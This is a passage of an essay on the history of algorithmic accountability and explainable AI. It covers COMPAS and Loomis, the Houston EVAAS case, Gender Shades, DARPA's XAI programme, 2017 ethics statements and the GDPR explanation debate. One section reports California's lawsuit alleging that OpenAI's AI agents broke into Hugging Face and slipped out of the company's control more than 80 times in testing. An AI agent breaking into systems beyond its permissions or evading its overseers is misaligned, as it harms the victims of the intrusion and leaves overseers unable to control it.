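If people flagged as high-risk are equally likely to reoffend in two groups, but the groups' overall reoffending rates differ, the false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups unless the predictions are perfect. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that the gaps ProPublica had found follow directly from this. She noted that these gaps can still cause harm, because if courts punish higher-risk people more severely, more people in the group with the higher reoffending rate will suffer for crimes they were never going to commit.

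In ProPublica's tables, the base rates of reoffending were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Both are probably too high. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake in building the data raised the overall rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, though it barely changed the error rates by race. A deeper problem is that the data record charges rather than crimes. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and a score that predicts charges accurately will reproduce it.

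ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about which kind of equality matters, and statistics could not settle that question. A judge wants a rating to mean the same thing for every defendant. In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica argued from the perspective of people wrongly classified as future criminals, who care more about the chance of that mistake.

The reporters found the gap without the formula, and disclosing the formula would not have exposed it, because the gap depends on what people did after they were scored. Disclosure would have helped more with errors in individual cases. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018), by Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, lists people with long criminal records and low COMPAS scores for violence. Someone may have entered their answers wrongly, or the formula may give little weight to a long record, and an outsider can't tell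 which. Researchers have tested simple published rules as a replacement for COMPAS. Northpointe defended itself in public, but a newsroom could not compel it to reveal anything or penalise it for refusing.

### Loomis and the trade secret

Seven weeks after ProPublica's article, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on the use of COMPAS in sentencing Eric Loomis. Prosecutors said Loomis had been the driver in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him a high risk on all three of its scales. The sentencing judge cited these ratings, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record in refusing probation, and imposed two consecutive sentences totaling six years in prison and five under supervision.

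Loomis argued that he had a constitutional right to a sentence based on accurate information, and that he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula. Writing for the court in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) rejected the argument. Loomis had received the same report as the judge, she wrote, and could check the 21 questions and answers listed in it, such as how many times the police had arrested him (12). He could not see how the formula weighed the answers, but he could argue that the resulting scores were wrong.

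Bradley also relied on the sentencing judge's statement that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. The judge said this after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and nobody can test whether it is true. If it is, a full explanation of the score would not have changed Loomis's sentence.

The court restricted the use of COMPAS. Judges may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Every report containing a score must carry written warnings, including that the formula is secret, that nobody has validated it on Wisconsin's population, and that it identifies high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals. Loomis's expert witness had compared the scoring to the way insurers rate groups of drivers. Wisconsin's corrections department says that a young, unemployed offender with an early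 first arrest and a history of failing under supervision will score medium or high for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence.

The warnings describe what judges don't know, which does little to help them decide how much weight to give a score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". At the hearing, the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and received few answers. Northpointe offered to submit a brief, but the court refused it. The two sides disagreed about whether COMPAS treated being male as a risk in itself or only compared men with other men. An explanation would have settled at least that question, which was one of the grounds of the appeal.

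The judge, not the company, therefore had to supply the reasons. Wisconsin's courts had already held in 1971, long before COMPAS, that judges must explain the reasoning behind a sentence. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017 (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*).

### The Houston teachers

Teachers in Houston had more success with a similar complaint. From 2011 the city's school district rated many of them with the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), licensed from the software company SAS. EVAAS compares the progress of a teacher's students on standardised tests with the state average. It then divides the result by its standard error (a measure of how far chance could have moved it) to place the teacher in one of five categories. In 2012 the district set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and in each of three school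 years between 20 and 25% of them left.

SAS treated its program as a trade secret and did not show it even to the district, which did not check the scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, despite having far more access to the code than a teacher would. The district also would not promptly correct a score it knew to be wrong. It told teachers that changing one score meant paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores.

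The teachers' union and several teachers sued. In his *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas ruled on the school district's request to dismiss their claims. His main precedent was a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested, and an appeals court overturned the dismissals. Smith thought teachers needed the same chance to test their scores, which would remain "a mysterious 'black box,' impervious to challenge" without SAS's information. He allowed their claim of unfair procedure to go to trial.

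The judge dismissed the teachers' other claims, including their argument that EVAAS was too unreliable to be a rational way of judging them. He reasoned that the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools", and one of the teachers' own experts had conceded that the scores had some connection with effectiveness. On this reasoning, a district may fire teachers using a poor measure, provided the teachers can check that their scores were calculated correctly.

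The district had explained EVAAS to its teachers by giving them an overview of the idea, a general description of the method, a guide to reading their reports and a list of their students. Smith found this insufficient because none of it would let a teacher discover a mistake in her own score. The teachers lacked the data and the code, and a more readable account of the method would not have replaced them. Smith did not order SAS to hand over the data and code. He wrote that the proper remedy was to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone.

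The district settled later that year. It agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not independently test, and to pay $237,000 in legal costs, according to the American Federation of Teachers' statement *Federal Suit Settlement*. The local union's president said this ended the practice, because no contractor was willing or able to meet the condition. Because of the settlement, no court decided whether any particular teacher's score had been wrong.

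### Google Photos and Gender Shades

In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer in New York, found that Google Photos had put pictures of him and a Black friend in an album labelled "Gorillas". He complained on Twitter, and a senior Google engineer replied within hours. Google apologised and said it would work on recognising dark-skinned faces better. Google Photos used deep learning, and the incident came less than five months after the first published ImageNet error rate below the 5.1% that Andrej Karpathy got when he labelled the images himself. ImageNet's top-5 error rate gives every mistake the same weight, whether a program mistakes a leopard for a jaguar or a person for an ape.

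Google first responded by stopping the program from using the label. When the magazine *Wired* tested the service with tens of thousands of pictures in early 2018, it still returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". Blocking the words kept the insult from recurring without requiring anyone to understand the network. Alciné had publicly asked what sample images Google had collected to get such a result. His question was about the company's choices, so Google could have answered it in some detail even if nobody could trace what the network had computed from his photograph.

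In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. The programs came from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++. Existing test collections consisted mostly of lighter-skinned faces, so the researchers assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries and classified each by skin type.

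IBM's program misclassified 34.7% of the darker-skinned women and 0.3% of the lighter-skinned men. The error rates for the same two groups were 34.5% and 0.8% for Face++, and 20.8% and zero for Microsoft. Skin colour did not fully explain the errors, because Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned ones. A buyer who knew only that Microsoft's program was right about 94% of the faces could not have known about these differences between groups.

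Buolamwini and Gebru tested the systems without access to the code. They submitted photographs and compared the answers with the truth, as ProPublica had done with the scores. A follow-up by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), found that all three companies had since released more accurate versions. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% and IBM's to 17%. Amazon, which the first audit had left out, had an error rate of 31% for the same group. Naming the companies seems to have worked as a mild penalty, but the comparison covers only a handful of firms, and IBM and Microsoft may already have been working on improvements.

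*Gender Shades* measured errors in software that guessed the sex of parliamentarians from their photographs, and those errors did not harm the parliamentarians. The audit is relevant here because companies were selling related face software to police forces, and a mistake by that software could lead to an arrest. But identifying a person is a different task from guessing their sex, and the error rates for one do not apply to the other.

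### How the cases came to light

All these discoveries depended on favourable circumstances. Broward County had to release its scores, but the same mistakes could have gone unnoticed in a county in a state with weaker records laws. The Houston teachers had a union with more than 6,100 members and could pay for experts. Alciné could see the label on his own photographs, whereas a defendant who receives a score cannot compare it with the scores of similar people. People who don't know that software played a part in a decision are unlikely to complain about it.

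Cases like these are good evidence that a kind of harm can occur, and often of how it occurs and which remedies people tried. They cannot be used to calculate a rate of harm, because nobody knows how many automated decisions were made in total or how many harmful ones went undiscovered. ProPublica's 45% is the share of wrong ratings among one group of people in one county, not a rate of harm. Calculating how many people the wrong ratings harmed would also require knowing how often judges would have decided differently without them. Loomis's judge said he would have made the same decision without the rating, but the Broward data do not show what judges there would have done.

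Counting the known cases does not solve the problem, since the count rises when more journalists look and depends on what counts as AI. The AI Incident Database lists the Houston teachers' case as *Incident 96* and gives the technique as "machine learning". But Smith called EVAAS, the system in that case, a statistical model, and cited Frederick Winslow Taylor's *The Principles of Scientific Management*, a 1911 book about measuring employees' work, as its forerunner.

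### Ordinary software and the alarm about AI

Alarm about superhuman machines did not prompt the court cases. The Houston teachers sued in May 2014, and that August the US attorney general, Eric Holder, warned against using risk scores in sentencing. Loomis's appeal had reached Wisconsin's highest court by the autumn of 2015, before AlphaGo's victory over Fan Hui became public. The justices heard the arguments on 5 April 2016, three weeks after the match in Seoul ended, but none of the three who wrote opinions discussed AI. They and Smith relied on older law about undisclosed evidence, such as a 1977 ruling against a death sentence based partly on a report that the defence had not seen in full.

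Other people connected these investigations with AI, mostly afterwards. Crawford and Calo discussed courtrooms and banks in an article about AI in October 2016, and Fast and Horvitz cited ProPublica's investigation in their study of attitudes to AI. News of AlphaGo may well have brought such complaints a larger audience, since editors had more reason to run a story about algorithms in 2016 than in 2013. But there is little direct evidence of this, and the complaints would have existed without AlphaGo.

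A teacher who cannot see how EVAAS reached her score is in much the same position as someone judged by a deep network, and a law can reasonably protect both, as the European right to explanation does. But disclosure would have helped the teacher far more than it would have helped Alciné.

Deep learning's successes are more closely connected to the failures of image software. In 2014 Facebook researchers reported that their DeepFace program could tell with 97.35% accuracy whether two photographs showed the same person, which was close to the human score. Buolamwini and Gebru point out that the test collection was an estimated 77.5% male and 83.5% white. Results like this encouraged companies to sell face software, and the makeup of the tests hid which groups it worked badly for. The near-human score contributed to the complaint because people trusted an average from a test that underrepresented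 much of the population.

### California and OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July. The agents ran on some of the most capable models in existence, deep learning systems that are superhuman at some tasks, but the suit rests on ordinary duties of companies. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants and describes the agents only as things the company built and failed to supervise.

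Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He also alleges that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights a whole community shares. He dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because he says OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them without proper oversight. Campolo and Crawford feared that AI companies would escape blame by asking how they could have known. Bonta argues that OpenAI did know, and proving this does not require him to explain why the agents acted as they did.

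He wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, recover any profits from them, and fine each defendant $2,500 for every proven violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). An OpenAI spokesman said that the suit singled out one company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

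The attorney general can demand information and a court can impose penalties, so two of the powers that Kun considers necessary for accountability exist, at least in law. Bonta complains that OpenAI has resisted his demand for information, answering his subpoenas mostly with published material and redacted messages. OpenAI acknowledged to his investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. The missing details are when the company lost control and what it knew at the time, which OpenAI could supply from its own records even if it couldn't explain any of its agents' decisions.

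## Research programmes and professional principles that asked for explanation

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a US military research agency, funded the best-known programme to make AI explainable. It planned the programme in 2015, announced it on 10 August 2016 and ran it from May 2017 to 2021. In 2017, a society of computing professionals, a conference of AI researchers and a group of critics of the AI industry also published calls for explanations. All of them gave some indication of why they wanted explanations, and fear of superhuman machines hardly features among their reasons.

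### Explanation in the 1970s and 1980s

Researchers were building programs that explained their reasoning about forty years before AlphaGo. The most famous was MYCIN, which a team at Stanford University wrote in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections. It applied several hundred if-then rules that the team had written with medical specialists. When MYCIN prompted the doctor for a fact, such as the site of an infection, the doctor could type "WHY" to see the rule that needed it. After MYCIN gave a conclusion, the doctor could type "HOW" to see the chain of rules behind it. These explanations were faithful because the program had reached its conclusion by applying those rules.

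In 1981 Randy Teach and Edward Shortliffe, MYCIN's main author, published a survey of what doctors would require of a computer that gave medical advice. Their top requirement was that it be able to explain its advice.

Displaying the rules was often not enough. William Clancey, who had also worked on MYCIN, gave the example of a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug stains growing teeth, but nobody had put that reason into MYCIN, so it could display only the rule. A doctor wondering whether to break the rule in an emergency would have learned nothing useful from this explanation, even though it accurately reflected MYCIN's reasoning.

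DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the announcement that invited researchers to apply for funding, cites work of this kind from 1975 onwards. One cited paper, from 2004, describes a US Army training game whose simulated soldiers could explain their actions, and already calls this "explainable artificial intelligence". DARPA thought the older programs could show their reasoning but cost too much to build and broke down too easily in the real world. The methods that replaced them worked better but could not show their reasoning, so DARPA described the problem as "to some extent, the result of AI's success". Its list of opaque methods includes deep learning and older statistical techniques such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

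### What DARPA wanted

DARPA's stated goal was for users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems, and appropriate trust includes knowing when to ignore them. The programme's web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, says "future warfighters" would need this. The agency wanted explanations partly so that the armed forces could use more AI. Its budget document *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2019) says openly that without explanations, developers, users and senior leaders would not feel confident enough to deploy AI.

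The programme covered two kinds of problem, intelligence analysis and autonomous systems. In intelligence analysis, software searches video, text and other data for events of interest, such as people loading two trucks, and an analyst decides which findings to pursue. The software raises many false alarms and can become less accurate as conditions change. The autonomous systems included drones that learn in simulation how to carry out missions. Their operators decide which missions to give them, sometimes in conditions the designers never planned for. An operator would use explanations to review what a drone had done on its last mission before choosing the next.

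DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) specifies a user who is an expert in the subject but not in AI. Applicants did not have to tailor explanations to people with more or less knowledge. An explanation had to give an "understandable rationale" for the machine's decision, but it did not have to persuade the user that it was correct.

This user works for the organisation that runs the system. DARPA's plans did not include explanations for the people in the trucks. An analyst who understands a recommendation can better answer for it to a superior, so the programme could still have helped with accountability inside the armed forces, but DARPA presented it as a way to help people do their jobs. Journalists more readily linked the programme to accountability. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), a progress report by David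 Gunning, who created and managed the programme, includes a slide of press coverage with a headline that refers to "DARPA's mission to make an accountable AI".

### Methods, measures and money

DARPA suggested three strategies. "Deep explanation" meant changing deep networks so that they learned features people could recognise, or training a second network to describe what the first was doing. "Interpretable models" meant improving methods such as short lists of rules. "Model induction" meant treating any system as a black box, experimenting with its inputs and building a simpler model that roughly imitates it. DARPA's example of this was LIME, a technique published in February 2016.

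The agency wanted all three because it believed there was an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), the slides for a meeting with applicants on 11 August, illustrates this with a chart that places deep learning at the accurate but opaque end and decision trees at the explainable but inaccurate end. Gunning calls the chart "notional", meaning that nobody had measured the positions. Cynthia Rudin, who had criticised the secrecy of COMPAS, objected in 2019 that the chart was a fiction and that simple models do about as well as complex ones on many problems with well-organised data. The chart still spread widely, and it supports the idea of a trade-off, which Campolo and Crawford distrusted.

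DARPA proposed measuring whether an explanation worked by asking users how clear and useful it was, testing whether they could predict what the system would do next, and checking whether they did their own task better and trusted the system to the right degree. Helping users to correct the system's mistakes counted as "extra credit". In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe the experiments planned for the first phase. Some participants would use a system with full explanations, others would use the same system with partial explanations or none, and others would use an ordinary system that could not produce explanations.

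None of these measures directly compares an explanation with what the model computed. The prediction test comes closest, since a false explanation should eventually lead users to predict the wrong thing. But a user can be pleased with a false explanation, and can even do a task better with one that happens to draw attention to the right part of a picture.

DARPA chose eleven teams to build systems and a twelfth to study the psychology of explanation. Gunning had told applicants to expect about $800,000 to $2 million a year for each team of builders. DARPA recorded $11.1 million for the programme in the 2017 budget year, slightly more than Musk's 2015 gift for AI safety research. This rose to $17.4 million in 2018 and $18.8 million in 2019, and the agency asked for $26.1 million for 2020. The four years total about $73 million, if Congress granted the 2020 request in full.

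### What the programme found

About 12,700 people took part in the teams' studies, 1,900 of them under a researcher's supervision and the rest alone, mostly online. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides from July 2021 by Matt Turek, who had taken over from Gunning in 2019, summarises the lessons. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved users' performance only on tasks hard enough for them to need the help, and were more useful when the AI was wrong, particularly in unusual cases. The effort of working out what an explanation meant could also make users perform worse.

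The preference is weak evidence of a benefit, because people may like explanations that do not help them. The finding about mistakes matters more for accountability, since people usually demand an explanation when something seems to have gone wrong. Turek's summary does not give the size of any of these effects.

He does give figures for a technique called Guided Zoom, which didn't need a person to read its explanations. After an image classifier gave its first answer, the technique found the parts of the picture that had most influenced that answer and compared them with the evidence the classifier had relied on in training. This raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on bird species, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dog breeds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft types. The gains are small, but they go against the assumption that explanation must reduce accuracy. The programme's managers later concluded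 that training a system to explain itself can sometimes help it learn.

Another team, from Rutgers University and GE Healthcare, explained a program's diagnoses of collapsed lung by showing radiologists similar images from its training data. The radiologists became better at predicting the program's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition. By DARPA's measures this was a success, since the radiologists had learned how the program behaved, but it does not show whether they would diagnose patients better with the program's help.

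The psychology team was supposed to build a computer model that would predict which explanations would work, but this proved too ambitious, and the team wrote a descriptive account instead. DARPA had also intended to set the builders common test problems in the second phase. It decided that it would learn more from a variety of problems, which may well be true, but the results cannot be used to rank the teams' methods. By the end, the managers thought that no single kind of explanation would suit everyone, just as a doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a colleague and to a patient. They also thought that researchers still lacked well-established ways to measure whether an explanation works.

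The managers also broadened their view of who needed explanations. Turek's slides add regulators and policymakers to the analysts and operators named in 2016. According to the slides, regulators and policymakers are concerned with whether decisions are defensible and comply with the rules. This concern is much closer to accountability, though few of the programme's studies seem to have been designed for these groups.

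### The ACM, Asilomar and AI Now texts of 2017

On 12 January 2017 the US policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computing professionals, published a *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability*. It concerned software used in education, lending, health care and employment, and did not mention machines outperforming people. The council observed that decisions can be opaque for technical reasons, economic reasons such as protecting trade secrets, and social reasons such as privacy.

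Two of the statement's seven principles concern accountability and explanation. Under the first, institutions should be responsible for the decisions of the algorithms they use "even if it is not feasible to explain in detail" how the algorithms reached them. Under the second, institutions are only "encouraged" to explain both the general procedure and particular decisions, especially in public policy. A bank would therefore remain responsible for refusing a loan even if it could not explain its model's decision. But the ACM council had no power to punish anyone, and the refused applicant would have to rely on a separate principle, which asks regulators to encourage ways for people to question decisions and obtain redress.

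That same month the Future of Life Institute, which had released the 2015 open letter, held a conference at Asilomar in California. The participants agreed on 23 principles for AI, keeping only those that at least 90% of them supported. Hassabis was among those who signed. Under the "failure transparency" principle, if an AI system causes harm, "it should be possible to ascertain why". Under the "judicial transparency" principle, an autonomous system involved in a court's decision should provide "a satisfactory explanation auditable by a competent human authority".

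COMPAS would probably have failed the second test in the Loomis case, where even the justices of Wisconsin's highest court could not find out how it treated a defendant's sex. The principle does not, however, entitle the defendant to see the explanation, and the failure principle does not specify who should investigate or whether the victim should hear the result. Even so, the principles were a change from the 2015 research agenda promoted by the same institute, which had no item on systems that give reasons. ProPublica's investigation and the Loomis ruling had appeared between the two, and the courts are the only institution for which the Asilomar principles specifically require an explanation. The principles cite neither case, but both are likelier sources for the principle on courts than a game of Go.

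The AI Now Institute at New York University went further in October 2017 with its *AI Now 2017 Report*, by Alexander Campolo, Madelyn Sanfilippo, Meredith Whittaker and Kate Crawford. The report's first recommendation is that core public agencies, such as those responsible for criminal justice, health care, welfare and education, should stop using "black box" systems. At a minimum, it says, such systems should be open to public auditing, testing and review. The recommendation covers software licensed from companies as well as software agencies write themselves, so it addresses secrecy as well as complexity. Under it, an agency that cannot open its system to review has to give the system up.

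It sets a lower minimum than a right to an explanation would. An auditor could test a deep network on thousands of cases and publish the error rates, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with face software, and still nobody could tell a particular person why the network judged them as it did.

### Norvig, Hinton and the debate at NIPS

Some leading AI researchers thought the demand for explanation was a mistake. Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google and Stuart Russell's co-author on the standard AI textbook, questioned its value at an event in Sydney in June 2017. He cited psychologists' findings that people often decide first and produce an explanation only when asked, and that the explanation may not be the true one. He thought machine learning might work the same way, with one system trained to give answers and another trained to justify them. He preferred to check a system's decisions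 over time for signs of bias.

There is good evidence for Norvig's claim about people. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right but said they had chosen it for its quality, and nearly all denied that its position could have mattered. Norvig's prediction about machines also fairly described something DARPA had asked for, since its announcement included the idea of using "story generation" to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning.

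Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's creators and by then also at Google, told *Wired* in December 2018 that it would be "a complete disaster" if regulators insisted that companies explain how their AI systems work. He argued that people who hire staff rely partly on gut feelings and have to make up a story when asked to explain a choice. He thought regulators should instead judge AI by its performance, testing whether it is biased or whether it kills fewer people than a human would. Google had an obvious interest in avoiding such regulation, but that does not make his argument wrong.

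Testing a system's performance works for some purposes. ProPublica and Gender Shades both exposed unequal error rates without an explanation of the software. But someone has to decide which errors count, and ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about that. A lender also cannot test its refusals this way, and a Houston teacher cannot learn from a low error rate whether her own score is one of the errors.

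An explanation can also be useful even if it doesn't accurately describe how someone reached a decision. A bank manager who says that an applicant's income was too low has committed the bank to a standard, and if the bank lent to others with the same income and debts, the applicant has grounds for complaint. In a related argument, *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), by Finale Doshi-Velez, Mason Kortz and colleagues, noted that the law requires explanations from people only in certain situations and proposed requiring them from AI in roughly the same ones. Machines are easier to examine than people in one respect, because an investigator with access to the bank's software can raise the applicant's income and run it again to see whether the answer changes, which is impossible with a manager's decision.

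The most public argument took place on 7 December 2017 at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS) in California, two days after Ali Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy in a speech there. Rich Caruana and Patrice Simard of Microsoft argued that interpretability is necessary for machine learning. Yann LeCun of Facebook and Kilian Weinberger of Cornell University argued that it is not, and that people instead need assurance that a system works, which thorough testing can provide.

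Caruana based his case on his work with the pneumonia data. In the 1990s he had trained a neural network to predict which patients would die, and it was the most accurate model in the project. In 86% of random pairings of a patient who died with one who survived, the network gave the higher risk to the patient who died, compared with 77% for a standard statistical formula. But a colleague's rule-based model, trained on the same records, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Caruana assumed that the network had made the same error, and perhaps others that nobody could see, so the team decided not to use it on patients.

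More testing on the hospitals' records would not have revealed the problem, because asthma patients in those records really had died less often. A clinical trial might have revealed it, but would have put patients in danger. LeCun and Weinberger's argument was stronger where test cases closely resemble those in real use and mistakes can be discovered with little harm, as with software that sorts holiday photographs. Doshi-Velez and Been Kim had made a similar distinction in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, published in February 2017. They thought explanation was unnecessary where errors have no serious consequences, or where people have studied the problem thoroughly and tested the system in real use, but necessary where nobody can fully specify what the system should achieve.

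### The spread of guidelines

Ethics guidelines continued to spread despite these doubts. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena collected 84 of them from governments, companies and other bodies for *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), and found that 88% had appeared after 2016. Transparency was the most common principle, found in 73 of them, but no principle appeared in all 84.

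The 73 cannot all count as requests for explanation, because Jobin and colleagues used "transparency" to cover explainability, interpretability, disclosure and communication in general. A company that promised to tell customers when they were talking to a chatbot could be included. Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard University separated these ideas in *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), and found a principle of explainability in 28 of the 36 prominent documents they examined (78%). Accountability in some form appeared in 97%, but only a minority included a right to appeal against a decision, and fewer still a remedy for the person affected, so institutions promised explanations more often than recourse.

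Neither collection is a random sample, and the documents are not independent, because people who write guidelines read earlier ones. A principle can therefore become nearly universal even if few people concluded separately that it was needed.

### Did superhuman AI cause the demand?

The demand for explanation began before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, so that victory cannot have started it.

| Date | Event |
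|---|---|
| November 2013 | Zeiler and Fergus release a method for visualising what image networks compute |
| 2015 | DARPA plans its programme |
| January 2016 | DeepMind announces AlphaGo's victory over Fan Hui |
| February 2016 | LIME appears |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| April 2016 | The European Union adopts its new data protection law |
| May 2016 | ProPublica publishes *Machine Bias* |
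| August 2016 | DARPA announces its programme |
| January 2017 | ACM statement and Asilomar principles |
| October 2017 | AI Now calls for an end to black boxes in core public agencies |

DARPA had spent months on its plan before the public heard of AlphaGo's first victory over a professional. Most of the guidelines came after AlphaGo, the European law and ProPublica's investigation, so the order of events is less informative about what prompted them.

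DARPA already had the idea for the programme before AlphaGo's match, but it used AlphaGo as a familiar example when presenting it. In August 2016, Gunning showed applicants a slide on the need for explainable AI, with pictures labelled "Watson" and "AlphaGo" as examples of a new age of AI. By November 2017, the equivalent slide listed transportation, security, medicine, finance, law and the military as fields where people would need explanations.

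The announcement's citations support the same conclusion. They are to research on machine learning, on how people use computers and on the psychology of explanation, and don't include DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* or ProPublica's article. However, in 2021 the programme's managers recalled that in 2015 the press had been full of speculation about superintelligence and an AI apocalypse, and that everyone wanted to know how to understand and trust these systems. That mood may well have influenced them, but they wrote this six years later, and in 2016 the agency gave only practical reasons.

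Publication counts show when the field grew, but not why. For *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020), Alejandro Barredo Arrieta and colleagues searched a large research database. They found that papers on interpretable AI had appeared for years, but that interest in explaining AI models spread through the research community only from 2017, the year DARPA's teams started work. By 2023 Alon Jacovi had collected 5,199 papers for *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*. Some of this growth must come from the expansion of AI research in general, and some from DARPA's funding, since its teams published papers too. Some is also a change of label, because a researcher who had called a method interpretable in 2014 had good reason to call it explainable in 2018, after DARPA had adopted the term. Gunning and Aha write that DARPA preferred "explainable" to "interpretable", "comprehensible"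 or "transparent" to emphasise the psychology of explanation.

Deep learning's success did lead some engineers to ask for explanations before any of these programmes began. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus begin their 2013 paper, which DARPA cites, by noting that large networks had performed impressively on ImageNet but that nobody clearly understood why they worked so well or how to improve them. They were responding to AlexNet, which was still well short of the human score, and they used their pictures of its inner layers to build a more accurate network. DARPA also cites a paper unrelated to deep learning, in which Benjamin Letham, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues wanted to predict strokes with a short list of rules, because doctors already used a simple scoring system and would need to understand anything that replaced it.

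## Laws and court rulings on explaining automated decisions

The professional principles of 2017 carried no penalties, but the European Union had already passed a law that did. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) was adopted in April 2016 and has applied since May 2018. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for violating people's rights over their data. Until 2025, lawyers disagreed about whether those rights included an explanation of a computer's decision.

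This law originated before deep learning's superhuman results. In 1976, the US Congress gave people the right to know why they were refused credit. France gave people the right to know and contest the reasoning behind automated processing in 1978, and a European directive of 1995 gave people in the EU access to the "logic involved" in automated decisions. The European Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012, months before AlexNet won the ImageNet contest.

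### The text of the GDPR and the dispute over it

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

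Articles 13 and 14 require a company to tell people that it makes such decisions and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Article 13 covers data that the company collects from the person, and Article 14 covers data from elsewhere. Under Article 15, people can ask for the same information. The word "explanation" does not appear in any of these passages, but Recital 71 lists "an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards people should have. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of a European law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they are not binding by themselves.

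In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman of Oxford University wrote that the regulation would effectively create a "right to explanation", a phrase that became widely used. They based this claim on the promise of meaningful information about the logic involved. They argued that an adequate explanation would, at a minimum, show how a person's details relate to the prediction. People could then ask, for instance, whether a model was less likely to recommend a loan for a member of a minority.

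Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, also at Oxford, replied in a paper arguing that no such right exists in the GDPR. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining why it decided a particular case as it did. A company must give the notice under Articles 13 and 14 before it has decided anything, so the notice can only describe the system in general. Article 15 repeats the same words, including "envisaged consequences", which also refer to the future, so they thought it probably required no more than that. The drafting history also supported their reading, because the European Parliament had wanted to put a right to an explanation into the binding article on automated decisions, but the final negotiations left it only in the recital.

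On their reading, a bank could tell every applicant that it considers income, debts and past payments, but never tell a rejected applicant why it refused her. They did not welcome this, and recommended that lawmakers add an explicit right to an explanation. Their argument was strong as an account of what the negotiators had agreed, but weaker on Article 15, because a person can make a request under that article after the decision, when there are specific reasons to report. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles raised this objection in 2017, arguing that information is meaningful only if the person can use it to exercise their rights.

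### The ruling on a €10 phone contract

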